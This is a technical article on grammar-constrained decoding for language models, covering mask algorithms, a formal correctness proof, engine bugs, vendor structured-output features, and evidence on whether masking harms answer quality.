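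A language model's token boundaries differ from those of a grammar's terminals. In examples from Bhat and colleagues, a token may be a whole terminal (`true`), part of one (`tru`) or several (`}]`). According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025), this misalignment is the main source of complexity in grammar-constrained decoders.

*The Parser Already Knows* gives an example from formulas about fixed-width binary numbers, where the operators include `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. Suppose the model has written an opening bracket and then the tokens `b` and `v`. The parser has received only the bracket, because no operator is complete yet. But the lexer's state has narrowed the choice to those three, so the next token may begin with `a`, `l` or `o` but not with `x`. The decoder therefore has to track both the parser and the lexer.

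The engine that enforces the grammar also has to be fast, because it must compute a new mask for each token the model writes. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* lists vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for Llama-3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. The direct method is to try every token in the vocabulary on the parser. Park and colleagues timed the context-free component of a library called Outlines, which uses this method. It took more than three seconds per mask with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 13 to 15 seconds with vocabularies of 128,000 and 152,000 tokens. At the slower rate, a program of a thousand tokens would take about four hours.

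### How GreatGramma computes a mask

Park and colleagues' own algorithm, GreatGramma, does most of the work before the model starts to write. Bhat and colleagues explain it with a grammar for sums such as 1+2 and (1+2)+3. The terminals are N (one or more digits), +, the two brackets and white space, and the rules are

```
E ::= A | A + E
A ::= N | ( E )
```

Suppose the model has written `1`. More digits could follow, so the lexer has not passed anything to the parser yet. The token `+` would end the number, and the parser would receive N and then +. The decoder allows `+` because 1+2 begins this way. If the next token were `)` instead, the parser would receive N and then a closing bracket. The decoder masks `)` because no bracket is open, so no continuation could make the text grammatical.

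Now suppose the model has written `(1`. A parser keeps track of open brackets on a stack, which now holds one. The token `)` matches it, and (1) is a complete sum, so the decoder allows `)`. The same reasoning settles the other candidates:

| Next token | What the parser would receive | After `1` | After `(1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2` | N | allowed | allowed |
| `+` | N + | allowed | allowed |
| `1+` | N + | allowed | allowed |
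| `(` | N ( | masked | masked |
| `)` | N ) | masked | allowed |
| `)+` | N ) + | masked | allowed |
| stop | N, end of text | allowed | masked |

GreatGramma computes the second column in advance. For each lexer state and each token, it stores the terminals that the token completes, followed by one terminal that can come next. Bhat and colleagues call such a sequence a head. Many tokens share a head, as `+` and `1+` do here, so there are fewer heads to check than tokens.

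The algorithm also sorts the heads in advance for each state of the parser. After an opening bracket or at the start of a sum, the parser can read `N +` but not `N (`, regardless of what is on the stack. Whether it can read `N )` depends on the stack, so the decoder checks only heads of that kind while the model writes. The sorting works because a parser of this kind uses its stack only from the top, so if it can read a head with an empty stack, it can read that head with any stack. And a head that fails even when the stack is ignored fails with every stack.

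Park and colleagues compared their tool with other engines using simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python and three vocabularies of 32,000 to 152,000 tokens. They wrote five programs in each language and had every engine compute the mask at each token of each program.

| Engine | Preparation for one grammar | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2 to 5 seconds | 3 to 15 seconds |
| SynCode | 9 to 54 minutes | 47 to 71 milliseconds |
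| GreatGramma | 25 seconds to 4 minutes | 5 to 32 milliseconds |

A later method removes the remaining checks. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* proves that, for each token, the stacks on which the token is allowed form a regular language. A single finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no stack, can therefore read the parser's stack once and select a mask prepared in advance. The method computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines on programming-language grammars, and text generation ran nearly as fast as without constraints. Preparation can be slow for complex grammars, but users can share the result.

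### A correctness proof in Lean

This speed comes from shortcuts, any of which could make the mask differ from the one that step 1 defines. Bhat and colleagues, who include two of GreatGramma's three designers, therefore wrote the algorithm in Lean and proved it correct, in about 9,400 lines. They proved that the checker is sound and complete, meaning that for every viable prefix w and every token v, it allows v exactly when some further tokens complete wv to a string of the language, and allows the stop symbol exactly when w is in the language. They believe this is the first machine-checked proof of a whole grammar-constrained decoding algorithm.

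Soundness is the harder of the two properties. Suppose the checker allows a token because the parser can read its head. The theorem assumes that the parser has no dead ends, so some sequence of terminals leads from there to a complete text. But the lexer must also be able to produce that sequence from characters, and the longest-match rule can prevent this. In a language of lists of numbers, for example, the lexer cannot produce the sequence N N from 1 and 2 written side by side, because it reads 12 as a single number.

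A space between the digits solves this. The proof assumes that a universal separator is always available, meaning a white-space character that always ends the terminal before it and that the parser ignores. With separators in between, the lexer can produce any sequence of terminals once it has finished the current one, so a head, which looks only one terminal ahead, is enough to decide whether a token is viable.

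The assumption holds for some languages and fails for others. Bhat and colleagues proved it for a small language like JSON, a common text format for data, with the line break as the separator. JSON strings may contain spaces but not raw line breaks. They warn that the assumption may fail for languages where white space has meaning, such as Python and the configuration format YAML. In Python, a line break can end a statement and indentation marks which statements belong together, so a parser cannot ignore them. The original GreatGramma algorithm also needs the assumption, although Park and colleagues did not state it. They tested their tool on three languages, including Python.

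The remaining assumptions are easier to meet. Every character must be a token, no token or terminal may be empty, and neither the lexer nor the parser may have a state from which it cannot finish. To get the guarantee for a new grammar, one must prove these conditions for it but need not repeat the main proof.

The theorem starts from a lexer and a parser and does not cover building them from a written grammar. It applies to the Lean program, which contains a search that can take exponential time because Bhat and colleagues preferred a clear proof to a fast program. Park and colleagues' timings are for a separate Python implementation of about 900 lines, which the theorem does not cover.

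### Errors in grammar engines

The attempt to prove the algorithm correct exposed an error in the published version. Consider a terminal with the pattern (ab)*a, which matches any number of copies of ab followed by an a, such as a, aba and ababa, but not ab. An automaton for it needs only two states. Reading an a takes it from the start state to the accepting state, and reading a b takes it back.

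The published construction let the model stop whenever the lexer was in its start state, so that the model could output an empty text if the grammar allowed one. But the lexer also returns to its start state after ab, in the middle of an unfinished terminal, so the decoder would let the output end as ab. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by giving the lexer a separate start state to which it never returns.

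The error probably affects few real grammars. The lexer can return to its start state in the middle of a terminal only if every terminal could also complete the unfinished one. If the language also had the terminal +, the lexer could not be in its start state after ab, because + can begin a new terminal but cannot continue the unfinished one. The error's rarity also makes it hard to find by testing.

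Park and colleagues found more serious failures in other engines, all on ordinary programming languages. SynCode blocked tokens of correct Go programs with all three vocabularies, they suspect because it looks only a fixed number of terminals ahead. XGrammar could not process the Java grammar at all, and on Go and Python it crashed or went into an endless loop. However, Park and colleagues were testing competitors of their own tool, with grammars they had to translate by hand into each engine's format, and XGrammar has since had a second version.

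The test followed correct programs, so it could catch a mask that blocked a viable token but not one that allowed an invalid token. According to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, SynCode accepts some invalid tokens because it saves time by considering only the first two terminals of each token.

An unsound checker lets the model write something that does not parse, or leaves it at a point where no token is allowed, and the user usually finds out when the next program rejects the output. An incomplete checker makes the model write something other than what it would have written. That text still parses, so there is no error message, and the user may never learn that the mask ruled out a better answer.

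GreatGramma has a known gap of this second kind. In Java, the type of a list of lists is `List<List<T>>`. A lexer that takes the longest match reads the final `>>` as a single terminal, the bit-shift operator, where the parser needs two closing brackets. The Java grammar in the tests avoided the problem by leaving out such types. Park and colleagues suggest letting the lexer pass both readings to the parser, which can then choose between them.

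### Conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee covers only what the grammar expresses. A mask for Python syntax allows a program that divides by zero, just as the mask for formulas allowed a free variable.

The guarantee also covers only outputs that the model finishes. In the formula grammar, ¬¬¬ is a viable prefix, and so is any longer string of ¬ signs. Commercial services and local programs set a maximum length, and if the model reaches it while it is still writing ¬ signs, the output is not a formula even though every mask was correct. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) reports this kind of failure in diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Every output that still failed to parse under the paper's grammar constraint had exactly the maximum number of tokens. The models had repeated something, such as spaces or line breaks,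 until they reached the limit.

A decoder could avoid this by allowing a token only if the text could still be completed within the remaining length. The induction proof then applies to the strings of L that fit within the limit, as long as there is at least one. But close to the limit the mask would force a short ending, such as P(x) after ¬¬¬, even if it didn't suit the rest of the text.

A correct proof on paper also does not help if the engine in use has a fault. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* found that masking improved syntactic correctness for most models on most tasks, but usually left the score below 100 per cent. Such a score does not show whether the failures came from unfinished outputs or faulty masks. The paper also found masking with complex grammars, such as that of C++, impractical for large batches of requests, even with the second version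 of XGrammar. It proposes compressing the vocabulary to speed up masking. An operator who cannot accept the delay may switch the mask off or use a simpler grammar.

Finally, the program that receives the output must use the same grammar. If the engine's grammar is looser than the compiler's, the compiler will reject some outputs that the engine guaranteed to be well-formed. If the engine's grammar is stricter, the model cannot write some programs that the compiler would accept, as with Java's nested list types. Engines often use simplified grammars of large languages, so a mismatch is likely unless someone compares the two grammars.

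### History

*Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) traces parser-guided masking to PICARD, a 2021 system that used an incremental parser to check SQL database queries as a model wrote them. Synchromesh added some checks on meaning a year later, enforcing scope and typing rules as well as syntax, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Outlines, from 2023, turned a pattern into a finite-state machine over the model's vocabulary, so that the decoder could look up the allowed tokens for each state instead of recomputing them. SynCode and XGrammar then concentrated on making the enforcement of context-free grammars fast enough for everyday use. XGrammar did this mainly by sorting tokens in advance into those whose validity depends on the parser's stack and those whose validity does not.

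### Structured outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The large AI companies now sell this kind of constraint as a feature, usually called structured outputs, and its main use is producing JSON. A developer writes a JSON Schema, which describes the fields an answer must contain and the type of each, and the model's answer has to follow it. An ordinary program can then read the answer because its layout is known in advance.

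OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, promises that responses will always adhere to the developer's schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the service compiles the schema into a grammar, which then constrains token sampling. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* extends the same guarantee to the inputs that Claude sends to other programs. Google's *Structured outputs* offers adherence to a JSON Schema for its Gemini models.

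The services differ in whether they accept recursive schemas, in which an object may contain objects of the same kind to any depth. With such a schema, a developer could ask for a first-order formula as a tree, in which ∀x has a formula below it and that formula may begin with another quantifier. OpenAI accepts recursive schemas, and its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* attributes this to the use of context-free grammars. Anthropic does not accept them. Without recursion, the schema fixes how deeply objects can nest, so a regular grammar is enough to describe the output.

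OpenAI supports some constraints on values that Anthropic does not. OpenAI's guide includes a schema for weather data that requires a temperature between −130 and 130, while Anthropic returns an error for any schema that sets a minimum or maximum value. Anthropic also limits the size of schemas, for example to a total of 24 optional fields per request, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. Grammars that track sets of variable names grow in a similar way.

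Both companies list cases in which the output may not follow the schema. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes priority over the schema. A program can detect this because OpenAI reports the refusal in a separate field and Anthropic marks it with a special stop reason. The length limit can also cut the answer off before it is complete. OpenAI's simpler feature, JSON mode, requires valid JSON but no particular schema. OpenAI warns that if the developer does not ask for JSON in the prompt, the model may produce white space until it reaches the limit, which is the same repetition that *Lookahead-then-Verify* found.

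Anthropic documents a further exception. If a schema lists the permitted values of a field, the model may return one of them with different capitalisation. In the company's example, the schema lists "Conversation topic 3" but the model may return "Conversation Topic 3". The request completes normally, without an error. A sound checker for the schema as written would have blocked the capital T, so the constraint Anthropic enforces must be looser than the schema. The company advises developers to ignore capitalisation when they compare values.

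These exceptions concern the form of the answer. On its content, OpenAI states that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes" and recommends clearer instructions, examples or simpler subtasks. It also warns that the model may invent content if the input has nothing to do with the schema. This can happen because the mask blocks the stop symbol until the model has written every required field. One of OpenAI's examples is a schema for calendar events with a name, a date and a list of participants. Even if the user's message mentions no event, the model must write all three fields before it can stop. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in such cases. A schema can also allow a null value for each field, so that the model can leave it blank without breaking the grammar.

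A schema may require little of an answer's content. In one of Google's examples, a schema for moderating messages, the answer must either give a reason and one of four types of spam, or give a summary and state whether the message is safe. The sample message announces a free cruise and asks the reader to click on a link. An answer that called it safe would follow the schema, as would one that called it a scam.

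## The case for letting the model write freely and checking afterwards

A mask is meant to control the form of a model's output, but it can also change the content, leading the model to write a formula with a different meaning or put a different answer in a JSON field. A parser that runs after the model has finished cannot change the content, because it only accepts or rejects what the model wrote.

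### How a mask can reverse a preference

Suppose a user asks a model for a formula in the small grammar, and the model begins in one of two ways. It begins with ∃y (opening A) 90% of the time. After opening A, it nearly always continues with y < x, a notation the grammar lacks, and it writes a grammatical formula only 1% of the time. It begins with ¬ (opening B) the other 10% of the time, and then it always writes a grammatical formula.

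A system that rejects ungrammatical outputs and tries again samples from the model's own distribution, conditioned on the output being grammatical. In the example, the model chooses opening A with probability 0.9 and then finishes grammatically 1 per cent of the time, so grammatical outputs with A have probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. It chooses opening B with probability 0.1 and always finishes grammatically, which gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A's share of the accepted outputs is therefore 0.009 / 0.109, about 8 per cent.

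A mask allows both openings because each can begin a grammatical formula, so A keeps its probability of 90 per cent. At the next step, the mask blocks y and rescales the remaining 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

| Opening | Free model | Chance of a grammatical continuation | Conditioned | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 8% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 92% | 10% |

Without the mask, the model writes grammatical formulas with opening B eleven times as often as with opening A. The mask reverses this preference because it checks only whether an opening can lead to a formula, not how often the model would complete one. With y < x blocked, the model has to choose among continuations to which it gave very little probability. One may be L(y, x), which the user wanted, but another may be P(y), which also parses and makes a different claim.

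This argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model's probabilities for complete grammatical formulas are a better guide to the right answer than its probabilities for openings. The model may have chosen ∃y because the user's sentence does claim that something exists, and made an error only in the notation. Conditioning then lowers the probability of the right opening because of an error that a mask might have corrected. So the difference between the two distributions does not by itself show that checking afterwards gives more correct answers, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

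### When masking and conditioning agree

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, define the future validity Φ(v) of a token v as the probability that the free model, having written v, finishes with a grammatical text. In the example, Φ is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. They state that weighting the allowed tokens by Φ turns masking into conditioning exactly, so the two distributions agree if and only if Φ is the same for every allowed token. Φ is roughly equal across allowed tokens in permissive grammars, where the model nearly always finishes grammatically whichever one it picks. It differs when one token leads to a part of the language where the model often makes grammatical errors.

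Nie and colleagues measure the gap with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the two-opening example it is about 0.82. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the distance was 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets with at most 16 symbols and three levels of nesting. On JSON formats with 3 to 24 permitted outputs, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. With a toy model on the same bracket language, masking produced strings that were too long, averaging 5.9 symbols against 2.8 under conditioning, and too deeply nested. These languages are small enough for a program to list every string, and nobody has measured the gap for a full programming language.

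Nie and colleagues also prove that computing Φ exactly is very hard for context-free grammars in general. If a model picks every symbol at random with equal probability, its chance of writing a grammatical string of length n is the number of grammatical strings of that length divided by the number of all strings of that length. Computing Φ for this model would therefore give the number of grammatical strings. For an arbitrary context-free grammar, finding that number is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

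### The cost of trying again

Conditioning by rejection doesn't require an estimate of Φ, but it can take many attempts. If a fraction p of the model's outputs parses, a system needs 1/p attempts on average, and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. In the example, p is 0.109, so a system needs about nine attempts. Qwen3-8B had roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of writing one of the bracket strings unaided, so resampling would take about ten million attempts.

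Models need few retries when they know the format well. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, had three models write TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Without a mask, 59 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's outputs parsed, and 90 per cent of Qwen-2.5-32B's did. At those rates, the two models would need an average of about 1.7 and 1.1 attempts to produce an output that parses. Qwen-3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion parameters, made syntax errors in only 0.2 per cent of its outputs, not counting those that ran out of time.

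Averages like these can hide requests that always fail. If nine requests in ten always produce output that parses and the tenth never does, p is 0.9 overall, but no number of attempts helps with the tenth request. Resampling also helps little at a low temperature, where the model almost always chooses its most likely token, so the attempts come out nearly identical.

A system can also send faulty output back to the model for correction. Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda (2026), in *Text2Model*, did this for MiniZinc, a language for describing scheduling and optimisation problems. They checked programs after generation because closed models such as GPT restrict access to the token probabilities that a mask has to modify. They gave GPT-5.2 1,318 problems and counted a program as correct if its solution matched the reference.

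| Procedure | Model calls | Programs that ran | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step, then write the program | 1 | 1,163 | 913 |
| The same, then review the program against the problem description | 2 | 1,246 | 927 |
| The same, then correct the syntax against MiniZinc's grammar | 2 | 1,271 | 956 |

The grammar step made 108 more programs run and 43 more correct. Much of the first gain probably comes from making a second call at all, since a review without the grammar made 83 more programs run. Of the 1,271 programs that ran after the grammar step, 315 still gave the wrong solution.

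Kadıoğlu and colleagues did not test a mask, so their result shows that correction works but not that it works better than masking. A corrected output is also not a sample from the conditioned distribution, because the model writes it in response to its own faulty text. Strictly speaking, only resampling preserves the model's preferences, which is the theoretical advantage of filtering.

### Answers without working

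*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started most of the public argument. It tested five small models of that time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on three reasoning tasks: solving school mathematics problems (from the GSM8K collection), joining the last letters of a list of words, and tracking objects as people swap them. The models answered in ordinary text, in a format requested in the prompt, or in JSON mode. Scores mostly fell as the format became stricter. On classification tasks the pattern often reversed. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was much better in JSON mode at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because a restricted set of answers leaves less room for error.

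Tam and colleagues found a flaw in their own comparison. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before working it out. They later tested GPT-4o mini with a feature that enforces a full schema. The scores below are percentages, averaged over differently worded prompts.

| Task | Ordinary text | Format requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
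|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last letters | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

Scores with the enforced schema were 2.9 and 1.1 points lower than with ordinary text on two tasks and 3.0 points higher on the third. Rewording the prompt changed several of these scores by more than that. The enforced schema also did better on all three tasks than a prompt that only asked for the format. For this model, the largest loss on GSM8K came from asking for JSON, without any mask.

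*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a strict format can hurt. If the grammar allows only a final answer of "yes" or "no", the model has one step in which to compute it. Earlier work had shown that a single step of a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do no more than a circuit whose depth stays fixed however long the input is. Such circuits probably cannot determine whether a directed graph has a path from one given point to another. If they cannot, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer this question correctly for all graphs in one step. A transformer that may write intermediate text can, in principle, carry out the steps of any algorithm one after another.

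CRANE extends the answer's grammar G to R G, where R allows reasoning text and G still governs the answer that follows. Its decoder alternates between free and masked text, and it scored up to 10 percentage points higher than both masked and free generation on symbolic mathematics and logic problems.

In one example from the CRANE paper, a customer hires a vehicle for several hours, some of them free, and pays a different rate after the first paid hour. Under a mask that allowed only the final expression, the model wrote a valid formula that also charged for the free hours. When it could reason without a mask, it set up the calculation correctly but made a syntax error. With CRANE, the formula was both valid and correct.

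The theorem is about what a transformer can represent, so it applies equally to an unmasked model told to answer only "yes" or "no". It therefore counts against formats that leave no room for intermediate steps, whether a mask enforces the format or a filter checks for it afterwards.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask. They gave six models 500 competition mathematics problems in three ways: with a plain prompt, with a prompt describing the JSON schema, and with that same prompt plus a mask. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

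| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt describes the schema | Same prompt, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Describing the schema lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. These losses probably have little to do with the difference between masking and conditioning. The schema in the paper's worked example has a single field, for the final answer. Asked for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81, the masked model returned 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. Every output that fits this schema begins with the same characters, so the forced opening does not favour one answer over another. A system that resampled until an output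 fitted the schema would have returned 27 about as often.

Reddy and colleagues' proposed remedy supports this reading. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the structured answer under the mask with the draft in view. On the equation above it returned 14. Across six models and four problem sets, drafting first raised the average share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 32.9 to 43.5 per cent. Small models gained the most. On GSM8K the 1B model rose from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent and the 14B model from 86.4 to 95.2 per cent.

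By the same strict count, the 14B model scored 47.0 on the competition problems when the prompt only requested the format, 47.6 with a mask, and 58.6 with a draft and a mask. So for a program that can read only the exact format, the mask alone was no worse than asking. It looks harmful only to a user who can extract a correct answer from loosely formatted text. Tam and colleagues also had models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. Most of the models scored almost the same as with ordinary text alone.

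People who favour masking can therefore accept nearly all of this evidence. They need only apply the mask after the model has finished reasoning.

### Code, configuration files and logical formulas

A model can develop its solution as it writes code, so the comparison by Biagiola and colleagues on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, is a better test of masking itself. They gave six models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, 159 short programming problems and compared free generation with generation under a mask that enforces types as well as syntax, using ten runs for each setting. Two of the models also attempted 390 further problems. Free generation solved more in every setting except two, where the difference was not statistically significant. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3 per cent of the 159 problems when it wrote freely and 72.3 per cent under the mask.

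The mask could do little for that model, since 98 per cent of the programs it wrote without the mask already compiled. With the mask only 91 per cent did, because some programs reached the time or length limit and the type checker sometimes crashed. The main cause was that the checker was incomplete and rejected some valid code. In one problem the model began a call to `isPalindrome`, which it had not yet defined. TypeScript allows a function to be defined after the code that calls it, but the checker could not handle this and blocked the name after `is`. The model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else, and the finished program compiled but gave wrong answers. Of 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the mask and the real compiler accepted, the checker rejected 982.

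To see what a complete checker would do, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, whose grammar is simple enough to enforce in full. They asked for 100 documents and counted exact matches with a reference. They also tested a grammar that differed only in forbidding the optional space before an equals sign, so `a = 1` had to be written `a= 1`.

| Model | Free | Complete grammar | No space before = |
|---|---|---|---|
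| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next (80B) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

With the complete grammar, the mask helped the weakest model a great deal, mainly by raising the share of its documents that parsed from 59 to 87 per cent. It made no difference to the strongest model, which had almost no syntax errors anyway. When the grammar left out an optional space, the strongest model failed almost completely, and 97 per cent of its attempts ran into the time or length limit. The space doesn't affect a document's meaning, but the model wrote it so habitually that blocking it disrupted the rest of its output. Grammars that forbade comments or a shorthand for nested fields did no harm, so the loss depends on how often the model would otherwise use the forbidden form.

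The strongest practical argument for checking afterwards is that nobody has to write a second grammar. A filter that used the narrower grammar would also have failed, by rejecting nearly everything. But the program that will receive the output, such as the TypeScript compiler or Python's TOML parser, can check the finished text, and it accepts every form it can use. A mask has to check unfinished text, which those programs were not built to do, so someone has to write a separate checker, and any difference between the checker and the program can lead to fewer correct answers.

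Masks do better where the target language is unfamiliar to the model. Reddy and colleagues tested six models on FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles in which the model translates English premises and a conclusion into first-order formulas and the theorem prover Prover9 works out whether the conclusion follows. With the format requested only in the prompt, all six models scored between 0 and 1 per cent, even with worked examples, because they produced hardly any grammatical output for a filter to accept. With a mask they scored 15 to 23 per cent, and with a free draft followed by a mask, 18 to 32 per cent.

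The scores are still low. No model did as well as random guessing, which would be right about a third of the time because each FOLIO puzzle has one of three verdicts (true, false or uncertain). Larger models did not consistently do better under the mask, with the 14B model scoring 18.7 and the 3B model 20.7. The mask turned unreadable formulas into readable ones, but most of these did not lead to the right verdict.

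### Corrections to the mask

Other researchers keep the mask and try to remove its bias. In 2024 a group that included Park and D'Antoni, two of GreatGramma's designers, proposed grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, samples repeatedly, records the ungrammatical continuations the model attempts, and subtracts their probability from the tokens that led to them. In the two-opening example, once ASAp has recorded that ∃y leads to y < x, it lowers the weight of ∃y from 0.9 towards 0.009, which gives the two openings the same proportions as conditioning would.

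The learning takes time, and it starts again for each request. *The Parser Already Knows* measured an average of 16.6 seconds per output for ASAp and 3.0 seconds for an ordinary mask, on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. With a full grammar for SQL queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output.

The paper's own method, SHIM, learns in advance from 1,000 free outputs per grammar, noting whether each one parses. It then fits a small statistical model that predicts this result from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction, which is an estimate of Φ, so the output is still guaranteed to be grammatical. On 12 of the 14 grammars, a simple version came at least as close as plain masking to the conditioned distribution. It was also slightly faster (2.5 seconds per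 output), probably because it produced fewer long, forced completions. Results on SQL were mixed, with plain masking still the closest on one of the four queries tested.

Nie and colleagues tried an estimate that needs less computation and looks one token ahead. It reduced the distance to the conditioned distribution by 14 per cent on bracket strings but increased it on all three JSON formats tested, where a single choice can change everything that may follow.

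None of these tests shows that a distribution closer to the conditioned one contains more correct answers. *GrammarRL* reports some evidence on this from a one-billion-parameter model on three tasks: translating English into the written labels for signs in sign language, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. One method drew ten masked outputs and kept the one from which the model could best reconstruct the input. Another also weighted the outputs to undo the bias of masking. The weights raised the score from 43.0 to 44.2 on the abstracts and from 48.8 to 51.1 on the names, but lowered it from 34.6 to 30.2 on the sign-language labels. If the bias were the main source of errors, the correction should have helped more.

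*GrammarRL* proposes changing the model instead. During training, the model writes several outputs under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each one without the mask. The score combines how probable the output is given the input with how easily the input can be recovered from the output. The second part is included because outputs that are merely probable tend to be generic. Across the three tasks and models of one to eight billion parameters, training raised the average score by 9.8 points compared with plain masking. The paper does not compare the method with free generation, and each new grammar requires new training.

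Biagiola and colleagues tried something similar for TypeScript, rewarding models for programs that the incomplete checker accepted. Under the mask, Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 72.3 to 77.6 per cent, below the 82.0 per cent it reached when writing freely. For Gemma-2-2B the gap nearly closed, but only because the programs it wrote freely got worse.

### A comparison that could settle the dispute

All the experiments that compare masked and free generation use open models of at most 80 billion parameters or small commercial models from 2024. Nobody has published such a comparison for the strongest current models. A fair one would give both methods the same model and prompt, let both start with free-text reasoning, and use a grammar that allows everything the receiving program accepts. Free generation could resample or correct its output until it had used as much computing time as masked generation,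 and an output cut off by a limit would count as a failure for either method.

If 99.8 per cent of free outputs in a common format already parse, a mask can gain at most 0.2 points by preventing syntax errors, and any larger difference would have to come from its effect on content. Comparing a mask with correction afterwards would be more informative for less common languages, where strong models still fail. When GPT-5.2 had only one call, 155 of its 1,318 MiniZinc programs did not run, though those failures may not all have been syntax errors. If a mask solved more of these problems than correction did, that would be a reason to build a complete checker for the language; otherwise the existing compiler would be enough.

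## The case for constraining meaning as well as form

Even a perfect mask for TypeScript's grammar would prevent few of the errors in model-written TypeScript programs. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, had six open models write TypeScript and found that syntax caused 6 per cent of the compilation errors. The other 94 per cent came from failed type checks, such as passing a number to a function that expects a string. Among programs that gave wrong results or none, syntax caused 3.5 per cent of the failures.

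A mask can enforce more than grammar. The proof that a masked decoder never gets stuck and returns only acceptable texts holds for any language, context-free or not, that has at least one string and a correct test for viable prefixes. If someone can build such a test for the programs that compile, the proof guarantees that every finished program will compile.

### Attribute grammars

Donald Knuth introduced attribute grammars in 1968 to connect a program's syntax with its meaning. An attribute grammar keeps the context-free rules and attaches computed facts, called attributes, to the nodes of the parse tree. Inherited attributes pass information down from a phrase to its parts, and synthesised attributes pass information up from the parts to the phrase.

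Two attributes are enough to exclude free variables from the small formula grammar. The set `bound` is inherited and `ok` is synthesised. Three of the rules are

```
F → ∃V F₁        F₁.bound = F.bound ∪ {V}         F.ok = F₁.ok
F → (F₁ ∧ F₂)    F₁.bound = F₂.bound = F.bound    F.ok = F₁.ok and F₂.ok
F → L(V₁, V₂)                                     F.ok = V₁ and V₂ are both in F.bound
```

At the root of the tree `bound` is empty, and each quantifier adds a name to it on the way down. In ∃y L(y, x), `bound` is {y} at L(y, x). Since x is not in the set, `ok` is false there, and that value passes up to the root, where the checker rejects the formula. This check needs only a single F with one set, even when the supply of names is unlimited, whereas the context-free grammar needed 2ᵏ copies of F for k names.

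*AGDecode* explains the technique with a small programming language in which statements such as `int a = 5` declare variables. An inherited attribute holds the symbol table, a list of the names declared so far and their types. Each statement adds the name it declares and passes the table to the next statement, while each expression passes its type up the parse tree. In `(5 + 2.3) + "oops"`, the inner sum has type Float. The language has no rule for adding a string to a number, so the outer sum gets the value Invalid, and the checker rejects the program.

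These calculations assume a complete tree. During generation the right-hand part of the tree does not exist yet, and some attributes depend on it.

### Can this expression still become a string?

Mündler and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a function that should report whether a text stands for a whole number. The model has written this much:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
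  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` holds a number, but `parseInt` requires a string. The table compares five ways to continue.

| Continuation | Mask for syntax | Mask for types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocked | blocked | a bracket is still open |
| `ber` | allowed | blocked | the program declares nothing called `number` |
| `()` | allowed | blocked | `num` is not a function |
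| `, 10)` | allowed | blocked | the first argument would be a number |
| `.toString()` | allowed | allowed | the result is a string |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With the type constraint, it generated `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

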